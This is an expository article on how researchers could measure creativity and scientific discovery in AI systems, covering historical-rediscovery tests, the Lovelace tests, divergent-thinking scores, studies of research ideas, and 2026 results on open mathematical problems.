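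Reproducing a series of discoveries would show more than reproducing one. Benrimoh and colleagues think that reproducing five or ten insights would be extraordinary. No single person has produced all of calculus, relativity and quantum mechanics, so a system that did would have a superhuman range. The 2026 article does not specify how many discoveries a system would need for a full pass.

The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding relativity in any one run, and otherwise produces a wrong theory with equal confidence. In 1,000 runs, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Modern examiners would spot the right theory immediately, but physicists in 1905 would have had to test hundreds of wrong ones to find it. A pass is therefore convincing only if the developers report every run, or if the system picks out its best theory.

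### Discoveries nobody has made yet

Benrimoh and colleagues want systems that pass to move on to a forward-looking version of the test. The system would train on everything people know now and work on unsolved problems, first in mathematics and physics, where experts can verify a solution, and then in fields like medicine and politics, where several answers may be right. This version avoids the shortage of text and the need to hide later knowledge, and it no longer limits the system to discoveries people have already made. However, examiners would have no known answer to check against and may need years to find out whether a new theory is correct.

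A compromise is to use discoveries that people have made but not yet published. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues mention an AI system that was given only introductory information about a problem in microbiology and proposed a hypothesis that matched researchers' unpublished findings. Wolf similarly suggests testing models on a recent discovery that they can't yet know about. A modern model could then use all its knowledge, and the examiners could still compare its answer with a known one. They would have to check that earlier papers hadn't revealed the idea, and they could use each discovery only until it was published.

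*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes artificial worlds with hidden laws as an alternative to historical tests. The designers know the laws, but no existing text could reveal them to the model. In a simple experiment of this kind, Sendhil Mullainathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues trained a model on many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity. According to 科技日报, the model came up with a different wrong law for each system.

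Artificial worlds could also help explain why a system fails the forward-looking version of the test. If the system regularly found hidden laws in simulations, or rediscovered relativity, but produced no comparable new theory about the real world, the remaining laws of physics might be too complicated to find or too hard to test.

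## How to score creativity and open-ended discovery

If a system proposes something nobody has thought of, examiners have no known answer to compare it with, unlike in the Einstein Test. They have to decide whether the idea is new and whether it is good. Newness is hard to judge because every idea reuses older ones, and part of the idea may have come from the people who built the system.

Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician, a program from the late 1970s, started with simple mathematical concepts, combined and varied them, and kept the ones that seemed interesting. It reportedly rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes), according to Alvin Djajadikerta's essay for Asimov Press. But many of its concepts were already implicit in how Lenat had represented mathematics in the program. A test that scored only the output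 would have credited the program with some of Lenat's work.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Margaret Boden, a British philosopher of cognitive science, considers an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. In *The Creative Mind* (1990) she separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to everyone. A child who works out Pythagoras' theorem without help is being creative, although the theorem is more than 2,000 years old. The Einstein Test relies on this distinction, because relativity would be new to the system but not to the examiners.

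Boden also distinguishes three ways of reaching a new idea:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to a solar system.
- Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted style or set of rules. A new chess opening is an example, and so is a new theorem that follows from accepted axioms.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, so that people can have ideas that made no sense before. Special relativity, for instance, dropped the assumption that time is the same for everyone.

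Giving credit only for transformation would be too strict, even though a language model's text is always a recombination of words it has seen. People make many important discoveries by combining ideas. Darwin, for example, took the idea of competition for scarce resources from economics and applied it to living things. The categories also overlap. AlphaGo's move 37 obeyed the rules of Go but broke a convention about where good players put their stones, so its category depends on whether conventions count as rules. Boden's scheme helps people describe what a system has done, but it doesn't give them a way to measure it.

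### The two Lovelace tests

In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he never finished, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci made her objection into a test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). A program passes if it meets three conditions:

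- It produces an output, such as a story.
- It can repeat the process behind the output, which rules out a hardware fault.
- Its designers, or people with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output.

The last condition makes the result depend on how well the designers understand their program. Story-writing programs of the time followed explicit rules, so their designers could trace a plot back to those rules. Nobody can yet explain, in terms a person could follow, how a large language model produced most of what it writes. A model can therefore pass with a bad limerick if the test requires that kind of explanation, but no program can ever pass if a complete record of its arithmetic counts as an explanation. A model that passes could also fail later, because researchers might work out how it wrote the limerick.

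*The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Mark Riedl, 2014) drops the condition about explanation. A human evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story or a picture, and sets requirements for it. One of Riedl's examples is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The program passes if the evaluator agrees that the work is of the right type and meets every requirement. A referee must also agree that the task is realistic for an average person.

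Evaluators can keep adding requirements until the program fails, and its score is the number of rounds it passes, averaged across evaluators. But evaluators check only the requirements, so a dull or unoriginal story earns as much as a brilliant one that meets the same requirements. The referee also rejects tasks that an average person couldn't do, so the test couldn't show that a program wrote better than any novelist.

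### Surprising but learnable

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) judge a series of outputs instead of a single work. They call a system open-ended if its outputs keep surprising an observer but become more predictable as the observer studies them. They argue that any superhuman AI must have this property, because it would have to keep finding solutions that no human could.

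In their definition, the observer has seen the first t outputs and tries to predict a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E[…] means the average over any randomness in the outputs. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets both of these conditions:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
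- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that, however many outputs the observer has seen, a more surprising one will always come later. Learnability means that studying more of the earlier outputs always makes a given later one easier to predict.

Suppose a system writes an endless mathematics textbook in which each chapter introduces one new technique and uses all the earlier ones. If a reader's loss on a chapter is the number of its techniques she doesn't know, then a reader who has learned only the first t chapters has loss ℓ(t, T) = T − t on a later chapter T.

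| Chapters read | Unknown techniques in chapter 10 | In chapter 11 | In chapter 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The numbers rise along each row, so the book is novel, and they fall down each column, so it is learnable.

The two conditions together exclude randomness. A viewer watching television static soon learns what it looks like, and later static is no more surprising. If someone keeps switching to unrelated channels, the viewer may stay surprised, but the earlier channels don't help her predict the next one.

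Now suppose the reader can remember only six techniques. After six chapters, there are four techniques in chapter 10 that she doesn't know, and after nine chapters there are still four. The book is no longer learnable for her, so by the definition it is no longer open-ended for her, though it would be for a reader with a better memory. Hughes and colleagues accept this consequence. They regard AlphaGo as open-ended for expert players, who improved by studying its games, but note that such a program's style eventually becomes too unusual for an average player to learn from. They expect superhuman intelligence to interest people only as far as people can learn to understand it.

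This makes the definition unreliable just where a test of superhuman ability needs it. Imagine a second system whose chapter T is a string of T random digits. A reader who guesses the digits gets about nine in ten wrong, so longer chapters produce more errors, and studying doesn't help. A reader who has reached her limit can't tell the excellent textbook from the random digits, because both keep getting more surprising and she can learn nothing more from either. With a human observer, the test therefore can't measure beyond what people can learn. That limit is well above what people can discover, since most physics students learn relativity, which none of them could have invented.

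Hughes and colleagues suggest using language models as observers, which could raise the highest level of ability a test can measure. People could still check part of the result without understanding the outputs, by counting how many of the observer's predictions came true. Hughes and colleagues also discuss building systems that explain their work to people as they go.

The definition has two other weaknesses. It doesn't require outputs to be true or useful, so an endless fantasy saga with a consistent invented history could qualify. And because nobody can observe a system forever, an observer has to choose a time horizon, as Hughes and colleagues do for AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated world. AdA's new abilities began to level off after about a month of training.

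### Naming ten unrelated words

Psychologists have simpler tests of divergent thinking, which is the ability to come up with many different ideas. In one, people list unusual uses for an object such as a brick, and raters judge the answers. In the Divergent Association Task, people name ten words that differ from one another as much as possible, and a program calculates the score. The program represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it, then compares all 45 pairs:

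Score = 100 × (1 − average similarity of the pairs)

The similarity is close to 1 for words that people use in similar contexts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. An average similarity of 0.19 gives a score of 81, about the human average. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 80.86 among 26,585 people from 159 countries and regions.

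*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of creativity in people and language models, with answers from 100,000 people. GPT-4 and several other models released up to June 2025 scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the people averaged higher than any model.

That last result is less bad for the models than it sounds, because the average of the top half lies at about the 79th percentile if scores follow a bell curve. A model can fall short of it and still beat three-quarters of the population. Raising GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random, increased its average to 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores. The models fell further short of the average for the top tenth of people.

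The task also scores each list separately, which hides how similar a model's lists are. The word "microscope" appeared in 70% of GPT-4's lists, and "ocean" in more than 90% of those from the later GPT-4-turbo. People's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists. A thousand people would therefore produce far more variety than a thousand runs of GPT-4, even if GPT-4 had the higher average score.

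A high score on a task that asks for very different words may not indicate creativity. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) compares language models with a program that picks random words from a dictionary and another designed to score highly. Neither program is creative, but both can produce lists of very different words. In people, scores on the task correlate with other measures of creativity, but they may not in machines. When Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues asked models for poems and film synopses, human writers scored clearly higher on a similar measure of how far apart the ideas were.

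Zhuo and colleagues gave the word task to 35 models, ranging from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters, and collected about 700 lists from each. Larger models did better, but the gains shrank as the models grew, and the same happened when the models wrote film plots. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that size alone may not keep improving divergent creativity. The scoring could explain some of the flattening in the word task, because ten completely unrelated words score about 100 and no model can score much higher.

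Other comparisons of people and models contradict one another, probably because their methods differ, according to *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026). These tests also cover only the first step of a discovery, producing many ideas before finding out which ones work.

### Research ideas before and after execution

To measure something closer to discovery, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) asked 49 researchers in language processing for one research idea each. Each had ten days and was paid $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best ideas. All the ideas were for new ways of instructing language models, on seven topics such as bias, coding and mathematics.

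The competing system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each topic it looked up related papers, generated 4,000 ideas, removed duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. Si and colleagues then had a language model rewrite all the proposals in the same style. In a small check, experts trying to tell the system's ideas from human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

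Seventy-nine experts reviewed the proposals without knowing who or what had written them. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference was statistically significant no matter how Si and colleagues grouped the reviews. The model's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could have been due to chance.

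The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 researchers came up with their ideas during the study, and on average they ranked them in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The model had an advantage because its entries were selected as the best of thousands of candidates. But only about 200 of every 4,000 candidates were distinct, so generating more would mostly have produced repeats.

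The reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues split them into two groups and checked whether both groups rated the same ideas best and worst. The groups agreed 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Reviewers of finished papers at a major AI conference had reached 66% in a similar comparison.

For this reason, the team had 43 researchers carry out the ideas in a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). Each researcher was randomly assigned either a human idea or one from the model, spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of data, but not the method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

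| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas led at first, but after the experiments their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure, and they ended up behind. With 19 human ideas and 24 from the model, the final differences were not significant, so Si and colleagues could not confirm that the human ideas were better.

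This is partly because the model proposed studies that were too expensive. One idea had impressed reviewers because it involved native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out replaced them with a language model, and the new reviewers complained about the lack of human evaluation. This happened to six of the model's ideas, but leaving them out did not change the result. More important, reviewers of a proposal often assumed that the method would work, whereas reviewers of a paper could see whether it had.

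Even the novelty score of the model's ideas fell by a full point, although the methods had not changed. Experts therefore seem to rate an idea's novelty partly on the hope that it will succeed. In most cases, scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated, so experts could not reliably predict from a proposal how they would rate the finished work.

The results cover one kind of research and a model that is now obsolete, so they are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The method is still the best available way to compare ideas that nobody can check against a known answer, but it is slow, since 43 projects took more than 4,000 hours of expert work.

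### Can a language model go beyond its data?

Some researchers think no test will find the highest kind of creativity in a language model, because such models can't extrapolate to correct results that existing data and methods don't already cover. Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model trained on a fixed collection of text cannot be open-ended, because an observer who had learned everything in the collection would eventually stop being surprised by the model. They allowed for an exception if the model combined ideas in new ways and something outside it checked the results.

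A case from medicine illustrates Silver and Sutton's point that discoveries can lie outside existing human data. In the mid-nineteenth century, the physician William Farr found that cholera deaths in London fell with height above the Thames, and he blamed bad air that collected in low places. In fact, the low districts were nearer to the contaminated river. Djajadikerta argues for Asimov Press that an AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted which districts would suffer most, but could not have identified a microbe in the water as the cause, because nobody had recorded anything of the kind. This is a good argument against learning only from old records, but a weaker one against a system that can request new evidence, such as a water sample.

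In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Someone who knows that rain wets the street can deduce that the street will be wet after a storm. Someone who often sees wet streets after rain can infer the general rule by induction. Someone who finds the street wet and proposes rain as the explanation is using abduction. Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but structurally incapable of the abductive "jump" to new axioms.

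Zahavy's example is general relativity. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct in Newton's theory of gravity. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate. The only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers explained it by supposing another planet near the Sun. Einstein started instead by imagining a man falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity. Zahavy argues that this step depended on physical sensation, which a model that learns from text lacks, and that AI systems will need simulated worlds to act in. He accepts that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions.

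Results published since then weaken the claim that the limit is structural. Zahavy describes the ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of abduction, though without the physical part. A language model has now scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which requires working out a game's rules by acting. In July 2026, a model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when certain equations can be reversed. Finding a counterexample means starting with the rules and the desired result and looking for a case that fits, which matches one of Zahavy's definitions of abduction. He also doubted that models that struggled with basic arithmetic could invent new physics, but that comparison is now out of date.

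The mathematical result does not refute Zahavy's narrower claim, because the axioms were fixed before the model began and people had already asked the question. Nobody, including the teams that trained models on old text, has shown that a language model can come up with a principle like Einstein's when the data gives it no reason to look for one. Zahavy also limits his proposal about simulated worlds to the physical sciences, so mathematical results can't refute it.

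In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They sort discoveries into three rough categories:

- Category A is a new solution or capability, such as the transistor. Among AI systems, AlphaFold belongs here.
- Category B is a new equation or law, such as Kepler's laws of planetary motion. An AI system has found a formula for the concentration of dark matter.
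- Category C is a new principle or mathematical framework, such as calculus. They knew of no AI discovery of this kind in July 2026.

They don't think creativity is what AI lacks, and they cite AlphaGo's move 37, the Jacobian counterexample and a model's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system can easily produce novel ideas if it searches enough possibilities. The hard part is estimating which ideas will be worth years of work. A few outstanding physicists have a feeling for this, but they rarely write it down, so models have little to learn it from.

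The studies by Si and colleagues support part of this argument, since the model's ideas looked new but did not work especially well. They also suggest that ordinary experts lack the same feeling, because their ratings of the proposals predicted the results poorly. A system with only modest judgement might therefore choose projects better than most researchers do, though still far below Einstein's standard.

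Shalyt and colleagues also argue that training pulls models towards the consensus, while revolutionary ideas look wrong to everyone at first. The mathematical results are evidence against the idea that models are held to the consensus, at least where a proof can settle the matter. Mathematicians had spent decades trying to prove the Jacobian conjecture, and a model still found that it was false. Where no proof is possible, a model would have to defend an unpopular idea for years while the evidence accumulated, as Einstein did, and none of these results tests whether a model can do that.

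### The price in false statements

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that discoveries and made-up falsehoods are both absent from the training data. A model that never goes beyond its data therefore produces neither.

Their theory uses monofacts, facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 15% of the documents in a large sample contain a fact that appears nowhere else in it, the next document has about a 15% chance of containing a fact new to the sample. Statisticians use the same method to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Kalai and Vempala had shown in 2024 that a well-calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things occur, must produce falsehoods at a rate at least close to the share of monofacts. But they assumed that every unseen statement was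 equally likely to be true. Since false statements vastly outnumber true ones, this assumption would make discovery practically impossible for any learning method.

Uzunoglu and colleagues replace this assumption. They suppose that there is a frontier of plausible statements, each with a probability of being true between α and β, and beyond it a huge number of arbitrary ones. If γ is the average probability of truth among the frontier statements a model makes, then

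discoveries / falsehoods on the frontier = γ / (1 − γ)

If γ is one half, the model makes one discovery for every falsehood. If γ is 0.1, it makes one discovery for every nine falsehoods. A cautious model can improve the ratio by keeping to safe extensions of what people know, but its discoveries will be less ambitious.

The share of monofacts, μ, also limits the total. Leaving out terms for poor calibration and small samples, the expected share D of a model's statements that are discoveries satisfies

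α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ D ≤ βμ

where ρ is the fraction of the model's unseen statements that are arbitrary. Suppose μ is 15%, α is 0.02, β is 0.2 and ρ is one half. Then between 0.15% and 3% of the model's statements would be discoveries. In practice nobody knows α and β, so the formula explains what discovery depends on but can't yet predict how much of it a given model will do.

The researchers trained two openly available models on sets of 10,000 known materials and varied how many of the chemical systems (sets of elements, such as iron and oxygen) appeared only once. The models then had to name materials that had entered a public database after their training data ended. In a separate experiment, models had to find the change to a piece of DNA that would produce a given level of gene activity. More monofacts (facts that appear only once in the training data) led to more correct answers in both fields.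 On held-out materials from the same period as the training set, monofacts also led to more false answers. The effect remained when the researchers kept the variety of chemical systems constant, but disappeared when they trained the models on the same examples three or five times, which made the models' probabilities less accurate.

These were discoveries in a limited sense, because the models received the elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal structure, and had only to work out the formula. In Boden's terms this is exploration. The theory does let us state the disagreement with Zahavy more precisely. Zahavy in effect believes that a principle like Einstein's lies beyond the frontier for any model that learns only from text. If so, such a model could state the principle only by luck, among an enormous number of equally arbitrary falsehoods.

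The exchange rate applies to what a model proposes, before anyone checks it. Suppose a model makes 1,000 conjectures and 100 are true. If it can also write a formal proof for each true one, a proof checker can reject the other 900 attempts with little computation, and users will see only the 100 that are true. This helps explain why the strongest evidence of extrapolation comes from mathematics. In medicine, ruling out each of the 900 might require a laboratory experiment or a trial. Language models could not sort good ideas from bad in the study by Si and colleagues. The best AI judge agreed with the experts' verdicts on research ideas 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

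A score for discovery should include the failures and how hard they are to identify. If one system makes 10 discoveries in 100 attempts and another makes 12 in 10,000, a hospital would prefer the system with fewer failures, but a mathematician with a proof checker would prefer the one with more discoveries.

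## Open problems in mathematics

A model cannot copy the answer to an unsolved problem. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so people or software much weaker than the solver can confirm that a solution is right. This makes mathematics the easiest field in which to run the forward-looking version of the Einstein Test.

In 1769, for example, Leonhard Euler conjectured that two, three or four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power. Nobody could prove or disprove this for almost 200 years, until a computer search in 1966 found that

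27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224. Anyone with a calculator can confirm in a minute that Euler was wrong.

### From set problems to unsolved ones

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark originally consisted of problems with known answers. Mathematicians wrote them for the benchmark, and they range from advanced undergraduate questions to current research, according to an overview on systems-analysis.ru. When the hardest set, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, including the one remaining problem that no AI had solved before. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. Even a far better mathematician could score at most 2.4 percentage points higher.

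Epoch AI also keeps a collection of unsolved problems, each with a program, called a verifier, that can recognise a correct answer. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that this works for problems that ask for a precisely specified object that is very hard to find but quick to check, like Euler's four numbers. The human baseline comes from experts' estimates of how long a person would have to work full time for a fair chance of solving each problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports estimates ranging from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years.

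The problems also differ in importance. A solution to a problem in the top category, "Breakthrough", would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in mathematics. The first problem an AI solved was in the "Moderately Interesting" category. It was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to settle it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian had expected a solution to be publishable in an ordinary specialist journal.

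Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers, and its *Open Problems* names OpenAI as the only buyer so far. A developer with a verifier can test any number of guesses privately. A correct answer is still correct, but outsiders won't know how many wrong ones came before it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

*FrontierMath Erdős* points out that most open problems don't fit this format because they require a proof of a general statement. To check proofs automatically, mathematicians write them in a programming language such as Lean. In an ordinary proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician might write the numbers as 2k and 2m and note that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). In Lean, they also have to justify that equation by a rule of arithmetic, and Lean rejects the proof if any step lacks a justification.

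In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, a mathematician imagines receiving a proof from an unknown genius. Checking the proof on paper would take hours of study, but with a proof checker, the reader needs to understand only the statement of the theorem.

Stating an open problem in a formal language such as Lean requires care. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the Lean version left out "greater than 2", a model could disprove it in one line, because 2 is not the sum of two primes.

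Epoch AI used Lean for a second set of unsolved problems, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists 1,217 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, of which 652 are still unsolved. Bloom chose 68 that he considered both difficult and important. Google had already written 50 of these in Lean. Epoch AI had an AI write the other 18, and warns that those may contain errors.

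Five models each made one attempt at every problem, with no internet access and a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varying software. It solved five problems across all its attempts.

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
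| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The model failed in all 172 attempts at the other 63 problems, but it solved two others every time. Its overall success rate of about 7% per attempt is therefore a poor estimate of its chance of solving any one problem.

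All the attempts, including the failures, cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. If Epoch AI had published only the successes, readers might have concluded that solving an important problem costs a few hundred dollars.

The score may understate what models can do, because they have to write their proofs in Lean. An OpenAI model had earlier settled Erdős' unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points, in an 18-page paper. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove an earlier theorem that the paper only cited. A model could find such a proof and still run out of money before finishing the Lean code.

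Published solutions will also end up in the training data of later models, so Epoch AI plans to compare models only on problems that were unsolved at their knowledge cutoffs. This means the list will get shorter as models improve. The highest possible score is unknown, because some mathematical statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms, and one of the 68 problems might be among them.

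### OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). On 6 October 2026, it published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9%. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

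OpenAI had disclosed less about an earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August. It put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get them. If true, the success rate was about 2%.

The denominator matters because a success on its own shows only that a model can solve such a problem. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls this kind of result an existence proof. A mathematician deciding whether to give a model the problem she has worked on for years can't tell from ten published successes whether the model nearly always succeeds or succeeds once in a thousand tries. The October figures suggest a chance of about 1 in 11, if her problem resembles the ones OpenAI chose.

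The overall rate of 9% may not hold for well-known problems. If 1,000 of the 4,000 problems were obscure and 3,000 were well known, a model that made progress on 360 of the obscure ones and 12 of the others would have the same overall rate, but its rate would be 36% on obscure problems and 0.4% on well-known ones. The 372 also includes partial progress. GPT-6 Astra's rate on Bloom's selection was lower, at 3%, but it was a different model, had a fixed budget and had to write its proofs in Lean.

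Nobody records how many problems mathematicians try and abandon, so we can't tell whether a success rate of 9% is better or worse than a good specialist's. The range of problems is easier to compare. A person who spent one week on each of the 4,000 would need 77 years, and no mathematician knows every field the problems came from.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one contained a sign error that invalidated its argument and a construction the other two relied on. A checker such as Lean would have rejected the faulty step. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which leaves about 400 for people to read. Nobody could have read them all in a day,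 so the three withdrawals don't show how many errors remain.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A person and a model working together produced the best-known result of 2026. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and 1. Primes become rarer among larger numbers. Near a large number t, about one number in ln t is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln t for all values of t up to x gives li(x), an estimate of π(x), the true number of primes up to x.

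Riemann's conjecture concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. He proposed that, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, every value of s at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly ½. If so, the estimate can never be far wrong:

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x × ln x / 8π, for every x from 2,657 upwards

The π on the right is the constant 3.14159... For x = 1,000,000, the estimate is 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, so the error is 130, well within the limit of about 550. Computers had checked enormous numbers of cases, but no amount of checking could rule out an exception further on.

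On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, beginning with an easier setting and then moving to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof also covers a more general conjecture about a family of related functions.

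Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more than people have ever written in that language (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof checkers. Experts also needed to check that the theorem in the code was the one Riemann had proposed, as Yates (2026) had pointed out when the news broke (*AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's library of mathematics, and the organisation that develops Lean endorsed the code as a proof of the classical conjecture.

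Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so the human comparison group could hardly be stronger. But Claude and Alpöge succeeded together, and nobody knows whether Claude would have succeeded with a less expert partner, or Alpöge with a weaker model. The result shows that a specialist working with Claude could do what no specialist had done alone. It is a less clear test of Claude's own ability than the October results that came from a single prompt.

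### A faster algorithm and a five-page counterexample

An AI refuted two well-known assumptions in computer science. The first concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. Known methods took about n² steps, and researchers assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. The second concerned finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points, where researchers assumed that the exponent could not fall below 3. Many proofs that other problems have no fast solution relied on these assumptions.

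*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. According to Vassilevska Williams's note on the paper, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman then simplified and strengthened it. Their main contribution therefore came after the discovery, whereas Alpöge had guided the search itself.

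The new method is of no practical use. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than n². The method would halve the number of steps only for a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe. A benchmark that scored programs by their speed would show almost no improvement, even though the method overturned an assumption that much of a field depended on.

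On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, in a paper that names Claude as its author. The problem concerns operators, which are rules that turn each vector in a space into another vector. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. If a complex space has a finite number of dimensions, and at least two, every operator on it has an invariant subspace larger than a single point and smaller than the whole space. The problem was whether the same is true of every bounded operator on a separable (roughly, not too large) Hilbert space, the standard kind of infinite-dimensional space.

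The paper answers the invariant subspace problem in the negative by constructing an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. The Spanish-language blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that an internal model found the argument. Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and proof checkers accepted a formal version. A specialist can read the five-page paper in an afternoon, which would be impossible with 17 million lines of code.

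### Records for elliptic curves

Some open problems produce a number that can keep improving, whereas a proof either exists or doesn't. An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians want to know which fractions and whole numbers satisfy it. One solution to this equation is x = 3, y = 5. The line that just touches the curve at that point meets it again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which is another solution. Repeating such steps produces infinitely many solutions from the same starting point, so this curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and so on.

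Finding 32 independent rational points on an elliptic curve proves that its rank is at least 32, and a computer can easily check the points. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. If they don't, a test based on finding curves of higher rank has no maximum score.

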